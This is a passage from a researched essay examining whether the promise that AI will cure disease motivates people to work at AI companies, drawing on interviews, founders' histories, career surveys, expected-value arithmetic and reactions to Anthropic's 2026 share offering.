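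| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of explosive growth, if AI can broadly replace labour | 2100 | People don't remain a bottleneck |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 3.5% annual growth if AI progress is rapid | Late 2040s | Even very capable AI changes the economy gradually |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | American life expectancy of 95 if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | Health depends on access and income as well as discovery |

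## Who is drawn into AI work by this promise, and how do we know?

People can choose a career because of a promise that most forecasters doubt. A few people have left clear accounts of going into AI because they hoped it would cure diseases, as Yudkowsky did at 17. Many more who already work at AI companies mention ending disease when asked why they do it. But nobody has measured how many of them would have chosen other work without that hope.

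### What researchers say in private

The most useful recent evidence comes from Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco who reports on the culture of the AI industry. In June 2026, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, she described conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies. Some were friends and others were acquaintances or strangers. She spent about an hour asking each of them, off the record, how they thought AI would affect the world.

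Most of the researchers Sun spoke to expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. When she asked what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all said they had no idea. She says it is also not unusual for them to think there is something like a 10% chance that AI will kill everybody. Sun would probably not build a technology she thought carried that risk, so she asked them why they were building AI.

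Sun thinks the most common answer is probably that the world will be better than ever if AI goes right. In this vision, AGI will cure all diseases, people may live forever, goods will be very cheap and nobody will have to do demeaning work for a wage. Sun thinks the answer is sincere, and called the vision "genuinely inspiring to a lot of people who work in AI".

Sun also heard that someone will build AGI regardless, so a careful researcher might as well be involved and try to make it safer. Others wanted a financial stake in the outcome. Young people in Silicon Valley talk about a "permanent underclass" of people who own no part of AI when it takes over paid work and can never catch up. Sun calls the phrase partly an edgy joke, but she has met many young workers who took jobs at AI companies because they feared ending up in that class. A smaller group didn't much mind whether humans stay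 in charge. One influential man told her he was more interested in what AIs will do with each other in 1,000 years than in what happens to people next year, so the hope of curing disease is unlikely to motivate him.

Sun's conversations were off the record, so the researchers had little reason to flatter their employers, and several admitted to motives that don't make them look good. This makes her account more credible, but nobody else can check it, she gives no counts, and she chose some of the researchers because she knew them.

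Sun asked people to justify their work just after they had described the harm it might do, which also limits what we can learn from their answers. A researcher who joined for the salary or the interesting problems could sincerely cite the end of disease at that point, because it is the best reason to think the risk worth taking. Her interviews are therefore good evidence that the promise helps people stay in AI work, but weaker evidence that it brought them there. She also spoke only to people who had joined, so we don't know how many others heard the same promise and turned the work down.

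### Two founders explain themselves

Amodei's history is the best documented case of someone turning to AI for the sake of medicine. According to Big Technology (2025), which interviewed him and many people who know him, he cared almost entirely about maths and physics as a teenager and barely noticed the dot-com boom. He started a doctorate in theoretical physics at Princeton, but switched to biology after his father died in 2006 following a long struggle with a rare illness. Three or four years later, a new treatment raised the cure rate for that illness from 50% to roughly 95%, as Fortune (2025) also reports.

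At Princeton he studied the retina, because it let him record a whole population of nerve cells at once, and he co-invented a better sensor for this. He then went to Stanford to look for proteins in and around tumours that could reveal cancer cells likely to spread. The work persuaded him that biology was too complicated to understand without hundreds or thousands of researchers, and that AI was the only technology that might do their work. In November 2014 he joined Baidu, the Chinese search company, where he worked on speech recognition.

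Amodei told this story in 2025 while complaining about critics who call him a "doomer" and say he wants to slow AI down, so telling it helped his case. But his career changes happened when he said they did, long before he had a company to defend. Jade Wang, who dated him in the early 2010s, also says that his father's death shaped his path, so his motives are better documented than most people's.

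Amodei's motives are less clear after 2014. He became interested in AI safety at Google, worked on it at OpenAI, and left in December 2020 after long disputes over how OpenAI's leaders ran the company. The hope of cures better explains why he went into AI than why he started Anthropic. His father's illness shows how much getting a treatment a few years sooner can matter to a family, but it doesn't show that medicine needed AGI, since researchers found the treatment without it.

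Hassabis gives more than one reason for working on AI. In his 2025 interview with Perrigo, he said he had worked on it all his life because it could be the most beneficial technology ever invented and might cure all diseases. Later in the interview, he said the "whole reason" for everything he had done was the pursuit of knowledge. In Hassabis and Manyika, he said that as a child he was obsessed with the nature of reality and consciousness, and wanted to know what time and gravity are. McDowell reports that when an interviewer at Stanford asked what connected his various careers, he first mentioned how much he enjoys combining creativity with technology.

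For his 2026 biography *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby spent more than 30 hours talking to Hassabis and interviewed about 100 people around him. Mallaby is confident that Hassabis wants AI to be good for society, but told an audience that "his primary motivation is scientific discovery" (Fortune, 2026). In The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Hassabis says that at his desk at two in the morning, he feels that reality is "screaming at me" and trying to tell him something.

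These reasons are compatible, because a person can want to understand nature and also want the cures that might follow. The order of Hassabis's career fits Mallaby's view, though. He began by programming video games, then studied memory and imagination for a doctorate in neuroscience, and DeepMind played board games and video games before it predicted protein structures. But he says he has dreamed for more than twenty years of simulating a living cell, so that researchers could test ideas on a computer and confirm them in the laboratory. His decision in 2026 to give up running Google DeepMind and spend more time at Isomorphic Labs is consistent with caring a good deal about medicine, although he may have had other reasons.

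### People who joined and then left

Suchir Balaji gave the clearest account by a young researcher of being drawn in by this promise. He grew up in California and became fascinated by AI in 2013, when DeepMind showed a program that had learned to play video games. He joined OpenAI in 2020 after graduating from Berkeley. He told *The New York Times*, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2024), that he had thought AI could solve problems such as disease and ageing, and that people could "invent some kind of scientist that could help solve them". His idea is almost the same as Amodei's virtual biologist, and by his account he believed in it four years before Amodei published his essay.

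He left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years, according to an earlier Fortune article (2024). By then he thought the technology would do society more harm than good, and he objected to the company's use of copyrighted material. His account is more credible than a serving employee's because a critic of OpenAI had no reason to make its recruits sound noble. But it relies on memory, and he may have exaggerated his early hopes to make the story of his disillusionment more compelling.

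Other people left OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, said in 2024 that nearly half of the staff who once focused on long-term risks had gone, according to Nolan (2025). When he resigned, Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he believed he would lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. Being willing to give up that much money is much better evidence of a person's motive than anything they say in an interview.

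Job moves offer some evidence that the hope of faster science also draws people. In 2025 Liam Fedus left a senior post at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had helped lead the GNoME work on crystals, left Google DeepMind. They founded Periodic Labs, which is building AI systems that run experiments in physics and chemistry. *The New York Times* reported that more than 20 researchers had left large AI companies to join them, and that many gave up tens of millions of dollars. The researchers also received shares in a start-up that had just raised $300 million, so they may end up sacrificing less than it seemed. Still, they left well-paid AI jobs for a company whose main purpose is scientific discovery, though curiosity would explain the move about as well as a wish to help the world.

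### Where young people are going

In 2011 about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry, roughly as many as went to universities. By 2022 the share going into industry was 71%, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Nearly all of that increase came before ChatGPT was released and Amodei and Altman wrote their essays about cures and abundance. Companies could already offer much higher pay and far more computing power than universities.

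The evidence from the past two or three years is mostly anecdotal. A friend of Sun's who is doing a PhD in AI at Berkeley told her that about half the cohort had decided to graduate early, after only a few years, to take jobs at AI companies. Some had chosen their dissertation topics with those jobs in mind. Sun has also watched many independent writers and policy researchers give up their work to join the companies. She thinks so many people are making this move largely because they believe that anyone without shares in AI will have no economic power later.

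This account is second-hand and covers one year's students at one of the best departments in the world, a short train ride from the companies' offices. Students elsewhere may have fewer offers and behave differently. The students who finish early still leave with a degree, so they are not dropouts.

The companies and their investors work hard to get students' attention. In *Providence To San Francisco*, Kumar (2026) describes a two-day event for 2,500 students in a warehouse on a San Francisco pier. Y Combinator, which invests in very young start-ups, organised it. About 26 of the students came from Kumar's university, Brown. Altman spoke about AGI, followed immediately by one of Anthropic's founders, and later by Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. The chief executives of Cursor, Windsurf and Replit, which sell AI tools for programmers, talked about their products.

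Some young founders live and work together in "hacker houses", such as the one in an expensive part of San Francisco pictured in New York Magazine's *The AI Kids Take San Francisco*. Few of the best-known young start-ups have anything to do with disease. Three teenagers founded Aaru in 2024, and investors now value it at $1 billion. It uses AI to simulate how people behave, for market research and policy analysis, and its clients include the consulting firms Accenture and Ernst & Young, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Sun's examples are Cluely, which advertised itself with the slogan "Cheat on everything", and Mechanize, which aims to automate all human work. These founders show that AI attracts ambitious people, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the promise of curing disease does.

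Some students have left university because they fear AGI. In August 2025 *Forbes* reported that a student who had started at MIT in 2023 left because she thought AGI might kill her before she could graduate. Like the AI companies' recruits, she took the companies' forecasts of powerful AI seriously, but she went to work for a safety organisation rather than help build AGI.

Researchers' pay is easier to observe than their hopes. At the top end, Sun mentions packages of $100 million for researchers who move between companies. We can't tell from such an offer how much a researcher cares about money, because its size shows how much the company wants them, and someone who would have moved for $1 million would be paid the same.

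Some people turn down lucrative offers from AI companies. William Chen and Guan Wang were students when a small language model they had released for free became popular with researchers. By Chen's account, reported in Fortune (2025), Musk's company xAI then offered them a pay package worth millions of dollars, and they declined because they thought large language models had limits. They went on to found Sapient Intelligence, where they also aim to build AGI. A quick fortune clearly wasn't their main priority, but founders own much more of a company than its employees do, so money may still have been a motive. Chen's stated reason also concerns how to build AI rather than what to use it for.

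Data on job moves are also hard to interpret. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic's reputation for safety could explain this, but so could Amodei's essay about curing disease, published the previous autumn, or an expectation among engineers that Anthropic's shares would rise faster.

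### What the surveys asked

No survey found so far has asked AI students or staff whether the hope of curing disease brought them into the field. The closest is the survey in *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020). The researchers found email addresses for 2,325 people who had written AI dissertations at top American universities between 2014 and 2018, and 254 of them (11%) completed the survey between November 2019 and January 2020.

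The survey asked how important various factors were in making a job attractive. Room to grow, good colleagues and culture, interesting technical challenges, and the freedom to pursue their own research were each extremely important to between 64% and 70% of respondents. About half said the same of salary, location, and positive social impact.

Aiken and colleagues also asked respondents to pick up to five considerations that had mattered most in choosing their first job after the PhD. Respondents gave social impact less weight here than when describing their ideal job. Among American citizens, 42% picked social impact and 41% picked salary. Foreign graduates picked social impact less often. Of those working in the United States, 61% picked salary and 44% picked immigration concerns, which no American picked.

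People seem to give social impact more weight when they imagine a job than when they remember choosing one, which is a reason to be cautious about stated motives. Part of the gap between the two questions may come from the limit of five choices, which would lower the score of most factors. But the limit can't explain all of it, because location mattered more in the real decision than in the ideal one.

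This survey is now best read as a record of researchers' views before the release of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Just over half of the respondents worked at universities, and only 38% worked in the private sector, which included every kind of company. "Positive social impact" also covers more than medicine. A researcher who chose it may have been thinking of climate change, education or preventing misuse of AI.

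A newer study, *Learning AI Without a STEM Background* (2026), analysed 201 applications to an American course that teaches AI to people from outside science and engineering. Applicants mentioned using AI responsibly in 68% of the applications, social good in 65% and career preparation in 59%. They look far more idealistic than the people in the 2020 survey, but they were writing to win a place, so they had reason not to give a better salary as their only motive. Most of them wanted to use and judge AI systems rather than build them.

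In *Why Do We Code?* (2025), researchers interviewed 15 people about why they went into software engineering, and 14 talked about curiosity. Some also wanted to be among like-minded people or follow a role model. Fifteen interviews can't show how common a motive is, and the study wasn't specific to AI companies. But the interviews do show that curiosity and belonging can lead people into similar work without any promise about disease.

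Jacobs (2026), who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, offers a better way to ask about motives. His paper, *What is Work For?*, reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, who were asked whether they would leave their job if they were guaranteed the same income without it. Most would, but a fifth would stay even if the guaranteed income were 120% of their salary. People who valued their work for its own sake were spread evenly across income levels, so high pay in AI doesn't show that its researchers are mainly there for the money. Asking AI researchers the same question would help to separate money from other motives, but it wouldn't distinguish the hope of curing disease from curiosity.

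### Which motives matter most?

Sincere people can be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment described in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. People think much harder about a career than about stockings, so they may know their reasons better. But they also have more motive to come up with good reasons, because they have to live with the choice for years.

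Even accurate answers about why people joined may not show whether the promise changed their decision. Suppose 100 people join an AI company and 60 of them truthfully tell an interviewer that curing disease matters to them. If 50 of those 60 would have joined anyway for the pay or the technical problems, the promise recruited only ten people.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made modern AI possible, has been unusually frank about why he pursued it. According to The Wire's review of Mallaby's book, Hinton said at a meeting at the Royal Society in London that he expected AI to be used against ordinary people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was building it. Hinton replied, as *The New Yorker* reported in 2015, that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When he left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers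 of AI, he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Some of Sun's researchers now give that excuse as their reason.

Curiosity has the broadest support as a reason for entering the field. Respondents to the 2020 survey valued technical challenges and independent research, and curiosity also appears in Mallaby's portrait of Hassabis and in Hinton's confession, which is believable because it doesn't flatter him. Survey respondents rated good colleagues and career growth about as highly, so the wish to be among impressive people probably matters a great deal too. Sun says that safety work carries status inside the companies, partly because people like Hinton take the danger seriously, while start-up founders use "doomer" as an insult.

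Money and the fear of being left behind probably explain more of the recent rush into a few companies. Curiosity alone wouldn't make a student cut short a PhD, since universities are full of interesting problems, although the companies now have the most capable models and most of the computing power. Belief that AGI is inevitable removes a reason to refuse the job, without giving anyone a reason to want it. Some people have joined the companies because they want to make AI safe, and others have left for the same reason, sometimes at great personal sacrifice.

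The hope of cures was decisive for Amodei and, by his own account, for Balaji. For most others, the evidence suggests that it mattered less, as one attraction among several and as a reason to accept the risks. This could be wrong, because nobody has surveyed a representative sample of the people who joined after 2023, when the promise became much more prominent.

An August 2025 talk at MIT gives some idea of what one insider thought would persuade young scientists. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Sohl-Dickstein (2025), who works at Anthropic, told an audience that included neuroscientists to plan for machines that, in roughly two to five years, could do their intellectual work. He had been talking to a graduate student who expected AGI in about three years but still planned to finish a PhD, do a postdoc and look for a university job. He urged his listeners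 to stop living with that contradiction. He argued that no career was safe any longer, so they should pursue whatever they most wanted, and that neuroscientists might apply their skills to understanding AI models.

Sohl-Dickstein appealed mainly to his listeners' influence and pride. He said that small choices early in a period of exponential growth can have huge effects, and that this might be their last chance to make certain contributions they could tell their grandchildren about. Cancer came up as an example of how differently people see the future: people in biotechnology, where his wife works, list reasons why it will be hard to eliminate, while people at AI companies see no obstacles. When someone asked what he would do himself after AGI, he said he worried about it and would have to find a source of self-worth other than scientific research.

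## Why does the promise move people, and what do companies gain from it?

The simplest explanation of the promise's appeal is that people can doubt AI will cure most diseases and still think the chance is worth a career. Some historians and scholars of religion think the promise offers a very old kind of hope in a new form. Sociologists have asked instead how a shared forecast gets investors, officials and scientists to act together, whether or not it comes true.

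### A small chance of an enormous benefit

The case for taking the chance uses expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, spread this way of thinking among people who later joined AI companies. The journalist Karen Hao describes an early example in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025).

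In 2013 the philosopher William MacAskill argued that someone who took a well-paid job and gave the money away could do forty times as much good as someone who worked for a charity. He supposed that the donor could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one where the donor would have worked, which makes 20 units of good instead of one. He also supposed that half the good done in the charity job would have happened anyway, so taking that job adds only half a unit, and 20 divided by a half is 40. Hao calls these numbers arbitrary. If the two workers' charities were only twice as cost-effective, the donor would do eight times as much good, not forty.

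The inputs are even more uncertain for a job at an AI company. More than 188,000 people die of cancer every week, according to Transformer, or about 27,000 a day. If AI eventually ends those deaths, anyone who helps that happen sooner saves lives. The expected number for one employee is

lives saved = 27,000 × *p* × *d* × *r* / *n*

where *p* is the chance that AI ends cancer deaths, *d* is the number of days by which the company brings that date forward, and *n* is the number of employees who share the credit. The last input, *r*, is the part of the employee's contribution that the next-best applicant would not have made. The table assumes 5,000 employees and an *r* of 10%.

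| Chance that AI ends cancer deaths | How much sooner because of the company | Expected lives saved by one employee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 99 |
| 10% | 1 year | 20 |
| 10% | 1 month | 1.6 |
| 1% | 1 month | 0.16 |

An idealistic student could defend any of these rows, yet the top figure is about 600 times the bottom one. Including other diseases would multiply every row by up to six but leave that ratio unchanged. There are no past cases of AGI from which to estimate *p*, and nobody can observe when the cures would have arrived without a particular company.

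The same arithmetic applies to harm. With about 8 billion people alive, a researcher whose work raised the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million would cause 80 deaths in expectation. That would cancel most of the gain in the top row, and nobody can measure a change in risk that small.

Some of the researchers Sun interviewed said that somebody will build AGI whatever they do. Anyone who believes that should set *r* close to zero, which means that joining an AI company hardly brings a cure forward either. People can't consistently give both AGI's inevitability and the promise of cures as reasons for joining, unless they are joining to make AI safer rather than to make it arrive sooner.

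Still, the bet isn't foolish, since choosing medicine or teaching also involves guessing how much good one person can do. Writing the guess down at least lets others dispute it. The second row shows what a doctor who expects to save 20 lives would have to believe for AI work to look equally good.

This kind of reasoning changes careers. Sam Bankman-Fried, who studied physics at MIT, said he had wanted to be an academic until MacAskill persuaded him over lunch to earn money and give it away. He co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pledged up to $1 billion in a year to causes the movement favoured, and later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

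### A hope with a religious shape

The historian David Noble traced the hope back more than a thousand years in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that medieval Christian thinkers began to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost in the Fall. In his account, the same longing survived among the engineers who worked on space travel, genetic engineering and AI, many of whom weren't religious. Francis Bacon, a central figure in this history, wrote in 1620 that faith could repair humanity's loss of innocence, and the arts and sciences its loss of power over nature. A list of goals published with his *New Atlantis* a few years later includes prolonging life, restoring youth to some degree and curing diseases considered incurable.

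Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a closer comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, the present world is deeply flawed, a break in history is coming, and people will then live in a perfect world, in new bodies that don't decay. In the modern version, computers provide the new bodies. Geraci also thought such books raised the prestige of robotics and AI and helped researchers win support.

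Hao recalled interviewing some people "whose voices were shaking from the fervor of their beliefs in AGI" (Bellan, 2025, *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*). In *Gods and Demons*, she applies the comparison to people who fear AGI as well as to those who welcome it. She writes that both groups treat AGI as nearly inevitable and claim the moral authority to control it, but differ over whether to warn of hell or describe heaven. She also writes that effective altruists in Silicon Valley largely worked, lived and dated within their own movement, which would make any shared belief hard to give up.

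By late 2026 the comparison to religion had become a common insult. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, accused the company of making "pious claims". The philosopher Megan Fritts, in a post that Marcus reprinted, called Amodei and his peers "cult leaders". Amodei had already objected to such thinking in his 2024 essay, where he wrote that he was put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and that it was dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms. In January 2026 he also warned against thinking about AI's risks "in a quasi-religious way".

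A forecast can resemble a religious hope and still be right. Whether AI will cure cancer depends on cells, drugs and trials. Part of Bacon's list, for example, came true. Doctors still can't restore youth, but people live much longer on average than they did in his time. His hope of curing incurable diseases was also a reasonable forecast, and about three centuries later antibiotics could cure tuberculosis and leprosy.

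The comparison is more useful as a warning about how people hold the belief. If believers never set a date, or treat every doubter as someone who hasn't understood, outsiders can learn very little from their confidence. Transformer reports that people in the industry often dismiss doubts about superintelligence as a failure to grasp its potential. But while prophets usually avoid setting dates, Amodei has named four diseases and given them less than a decade, so anyone will be able to check his prediction in 2036. Yudkowsky's change of mind also shows that a person can hold the hope very strongly and still respond to an argument.

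### A forecast that organises people

Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher who studies technology and society, argued in *Promising Technology* (1993) that once enough people accept a promise, fulfilling it becomes a requirement. Scientists put it in their grant applications, companies plan for it and governments worry about falling behind. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente developed the idea in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). In their account, expectations about the future don't have to be accurate to attract money, justify decisions and help people in different organisations coordinate.

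A forecast sometimes comes true partly because people act on it. Moore's law began as a forecast of how quickly chips would improve. Chipmakers and their suppliers then planned to keep up with it, each expecting the others to do the same, and for decades they managed it. But they could do this because they made the chips. Investors who believe in AI cures can pay for more laboratories and trials, which may bring some cures closer, but they can't make a tumour respond to a drug.

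The promise of cures has attracted a great deal of money. Investors and companies put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024, according to Transformer. Some public money has followed. In August 2026, Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, explained its investment in Isomorphic Labs by saying the company was "compressing decades of pharmaceutical research into years". The fund described this as already happening, although no AI-discovered drug had yet received full FDA approval.

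The promise may also change policy. Transformer points out that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, joined Amodei this summer in asking the American government to streamline the approval of new treatments. Both expect AI to produce many more treatments. If officials agree, the new rules will apply to every drug, including those developed without AI, and will probably remain in force even if the expected cures don't come.

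Scientists can also join a company like Anthropic because they expect its shares to rise, not only because they believe it will cure cancer. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that three of the people behind AlphaFold, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Employees told her that people were leaving because they hoped to get rich from shares in companies about to go public, because rivals recruited aggressively, and because Google had fallen behind.

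Even fear of AI has helped the companies recruit. Hao reports that funding for AI safety research linked to effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. People on the movement's online forums encouraged one another to join OpenAI and DeepMind in order to influence them.

Unlike the others, this explanation accounts for how a promise can spread among people who privately doubt it. A minister who thinks the cures are unlikely may still pay for AI research because other countries are doing so.

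### From a cliché to an age of miracles

In its statements in the second half of 2026, Anthropic used the promise with different audiences. In August, Amodei wrote on X that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people think it is deceptive. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work.

Fidji Simo replied that he was "spot on", although she disagrees with him about most things, according to Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*. Simo was OpenAI's president of applications until she moved to a part-time advisory role while she recovered her health. She thinks AI could eventually cure all diseases, but that in many areas the lack of suitable biological data is a bigger obstacle than regulation. She is most hopeful about cancer, because researchers have spent decades collecting genetic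 data, scans and patient outcomes, while much less data exists for complex chronic diseases. Her company, ChronicleBio, which she co-founded, is building that kind of data, so she would benefit if others agreed with her. Javorsky, who doesn't have that interest, reached a similar view of the data.

On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes from the filing and the founders' letter that came with it. The seven founders told investors that AI would speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease,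 rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. The company also conceded that pursuing AI's wider benefits and guarding against its harms partly conflicts with the usual commercial motives.

The next day Anthropic announced research partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines, and said it had begun its own drug programmes. Some are for rare childhood diseases, including forms of muscular dystrophy. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, reports that most of the work has not reached human testing.

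In a video for investors released on 10 November, Amodei forecast that cancer and three other conditions would soon be "relics of the past". He gave cures a deadline, whereas the founders' letter had presented them as a possibility. He added that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles" (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). He also said that a company that handles AI's risks well will have "the license to operate that society trusts".

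His belief had not changed much since August, when he was already forecasting cures for most diseases in 5 to 10 years. But he had told the industry that people no longer trusted this promise and that only results would help. Three months later, he went against his own advice and made a bolder version of the promise to people deciding whether to buy shares, while most of his company's drug programmes were still in the laboratory.

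### What the doctors replied

Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Rod Wong, a physician who is optimistic about AI and expects drug development to become much faster, objected that developers aren't allowed to skip steps such as animal experiments, manufacturing and talks with the FDA. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, offered a more modest goal. He thinks advanced cancer could realistically become a chronic disease that people live with, as HIV has.

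Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, used the words "complete BS" about a slightly different claim, that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years. Ramesh reports that Vertex evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds, and that none independently produced a working drug. This test is a useful warning about what AI drug companies can do now, but it can't show what much more capable systems will do.

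Wong's and Kirchuk's replies were collected by Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies who picked posts he agreed with, so they aren't a fair sample of medical opinion. Several of the posts he chose compare Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whom a jury convicted of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos, and one poster asked why she was a fraud and he was not. But Holmes misled investors about what her technology could already do. Amodei was predicting the future and said "I think", and Anthropic had disclosed that most of its drug work was at an early stage. However, one post of the clip on X had 2.45 million views, and most of those viewers probably never saw the disclosure.

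### Do the leaders mean it?

Someone who believed the promise could have made that video, but so could someone who was only selling it. Choices that require a person to give something up are better evidence, and Hassabis's decision to step back from running Google DeepMind in August 2026 looks like one. He told staff that he would be "leaning into" his role at Isomorphic Labs, and that he had always believed the most important use of AI should be to improve human health (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti (2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*) that nobody had forced him out, and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Albergotti adds that Hassabis had recently been at his most animated when talking about Isomorphic.

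Nolan describes less flattering circumstances. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed several release dates, and an engineer told her that the company had been moving staff out of Hassabis's control for some time. His colleagues in London couldn't tell whether his new job was a promotion or a demotion. Three engineers thought Google was moving power to its California headquarters, but the company denied this.

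Both accounts could be true, since someone who no longer enjoys a job may also do it less well. His next choice matters more here than why he left. He could have retired, founded another AI company or worked only on AGI strategy. He kept some of the strategy work but gave more time to drug discovery, which is good evidence that he cares about it.

Isomorphic is also a business. When Isomorphic Labs announced its latest funding, Ruth Porat, the president of Alphabet, said the money would help bring treatments "to market with greater speed". A company can't help many patients without selling its drugs, so the profit motive doesn't count against Hassabis. But his note to staff also gave AI's need to "prove its unequivocal value to the world" as a reason to cure cancer. Amodei had made nearly the same argument. Both men want the cures and also expect them to rescue the AI industry's reputation.

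The OpenAI Foundation's initial $25 billion commitment, which covers health research and protection against AI's risks, is far more than a company would need to spend on publicity. Anthropic's work on rare childhood diseases is less clearly generous than it looks, because drugs for small numbers of patients can sell for extremely high prices. The first gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for example, went on sale in the United States in 2023 at $3.2 million per patient.

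These sums are small beside what the companies spend on general AI. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is more than eleven times what the world put into AI for the life sciences over the period Transformer covers. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan built mainly on using AI to develop better AI. Amodei would answer that this is the way to reach the cures, since his virtual biologist needs a far more capable model. His argument is consistent, but it allows almost any spending on AI to count as spending on curing cancer.

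The products people can buy today are mostly general, such as Claude Code for programmers and Cowork for office tasks. In Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), president Daniela Amodei acknowledges a tendency to describe AI's benefits "in the future tense" and lists some that have arrived. The World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to write its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, aid workers used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Claude has also designed small proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step in making some drugs. These uses are valuable, but they are much closer to faster paperwork and better tools than to curing cancer.

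Anthropic has a product for scientists, Claude Science. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* described curing disease as the company's plan for growth and profit after its record-setting stock market debut. Investors therefore have a financial reason to want the promise to be true, and the company has a reason to keep making it.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published around the time of the share sale, makes a similar complaint about safety. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Its signatories include Nate Soares, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who became known for wanting AI to move faster, so the complaint comes from more than one faction. A few signatories run AI companies. Anthropic also seems unsure what motivates its recruits. It has asked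 job applicants what they would do if its "stock fell to zero", according to the headline of an article that Ramesh links to.

Amodei and Hassabis probably believe that AI will transform medicine. Amodei published his forecast two years before he had shares to sell to the public, and he had turned to AI to help biology a decade before that. The commercial interest shows more clearly in how he presents the belief. In 2024 he wrote about what would happen if powerful AI arrived. His best-known sentence of 2026 left out the "if", and he said it on the day his company began marketing its shares.

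### If the cures are late

Jory Bell, who leads investments in AI and biology at the venture capital firm Playground Global, worries about what happens if companies take billions of dollars to cure all disease and the cures don't appear. He told Transformer that they could be "potentially poisoning the well", because disappointed investors and patients might lose confidence in more realistic projects too.

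This has happened before on a smaller scale. IBM promoted its Watson system in the 2010s as a tool to help cancer doctors, and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project before shelving it in 2016. Watson's reputation suffered badly, but investors kept funding medical AI, and most of the $70 billion in Transformer's figure may well have come from people who knew the story.

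A missed deadline for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be much harder to overlook. Bell has a stake in this because he backs companies that collect new biological data. These companies may need years of funding before they produce a drug, so a sudden loss of confidence would hurt them early. It would also leave the next generation of AI models without the measurements that Simo, Javorsky and Bell all think those models need.

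## If the promise might be true, should AI be hurried?

If superintelligence would bring the cures, then every year without it means tens of millions of avoidable deaths, and anyone who slows AI down shares the blame. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, most of them from disease and old age. According to the Center for Humane Technology, people who want faster AI speak of an "invisible graveyard" of everyone who dies because a cure arrived later than it could have.

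The argument for hurrying AI is right that delay has victims and that they are easy to overlook. But it leaves out the risk that AI itself kills people, possibly everyone, and the chance that more time could reduce that risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed these dangers against each other in 2003 and again in 2026, and he reached very different answers because he counted different people each time.

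### Counting people who don't exist yet

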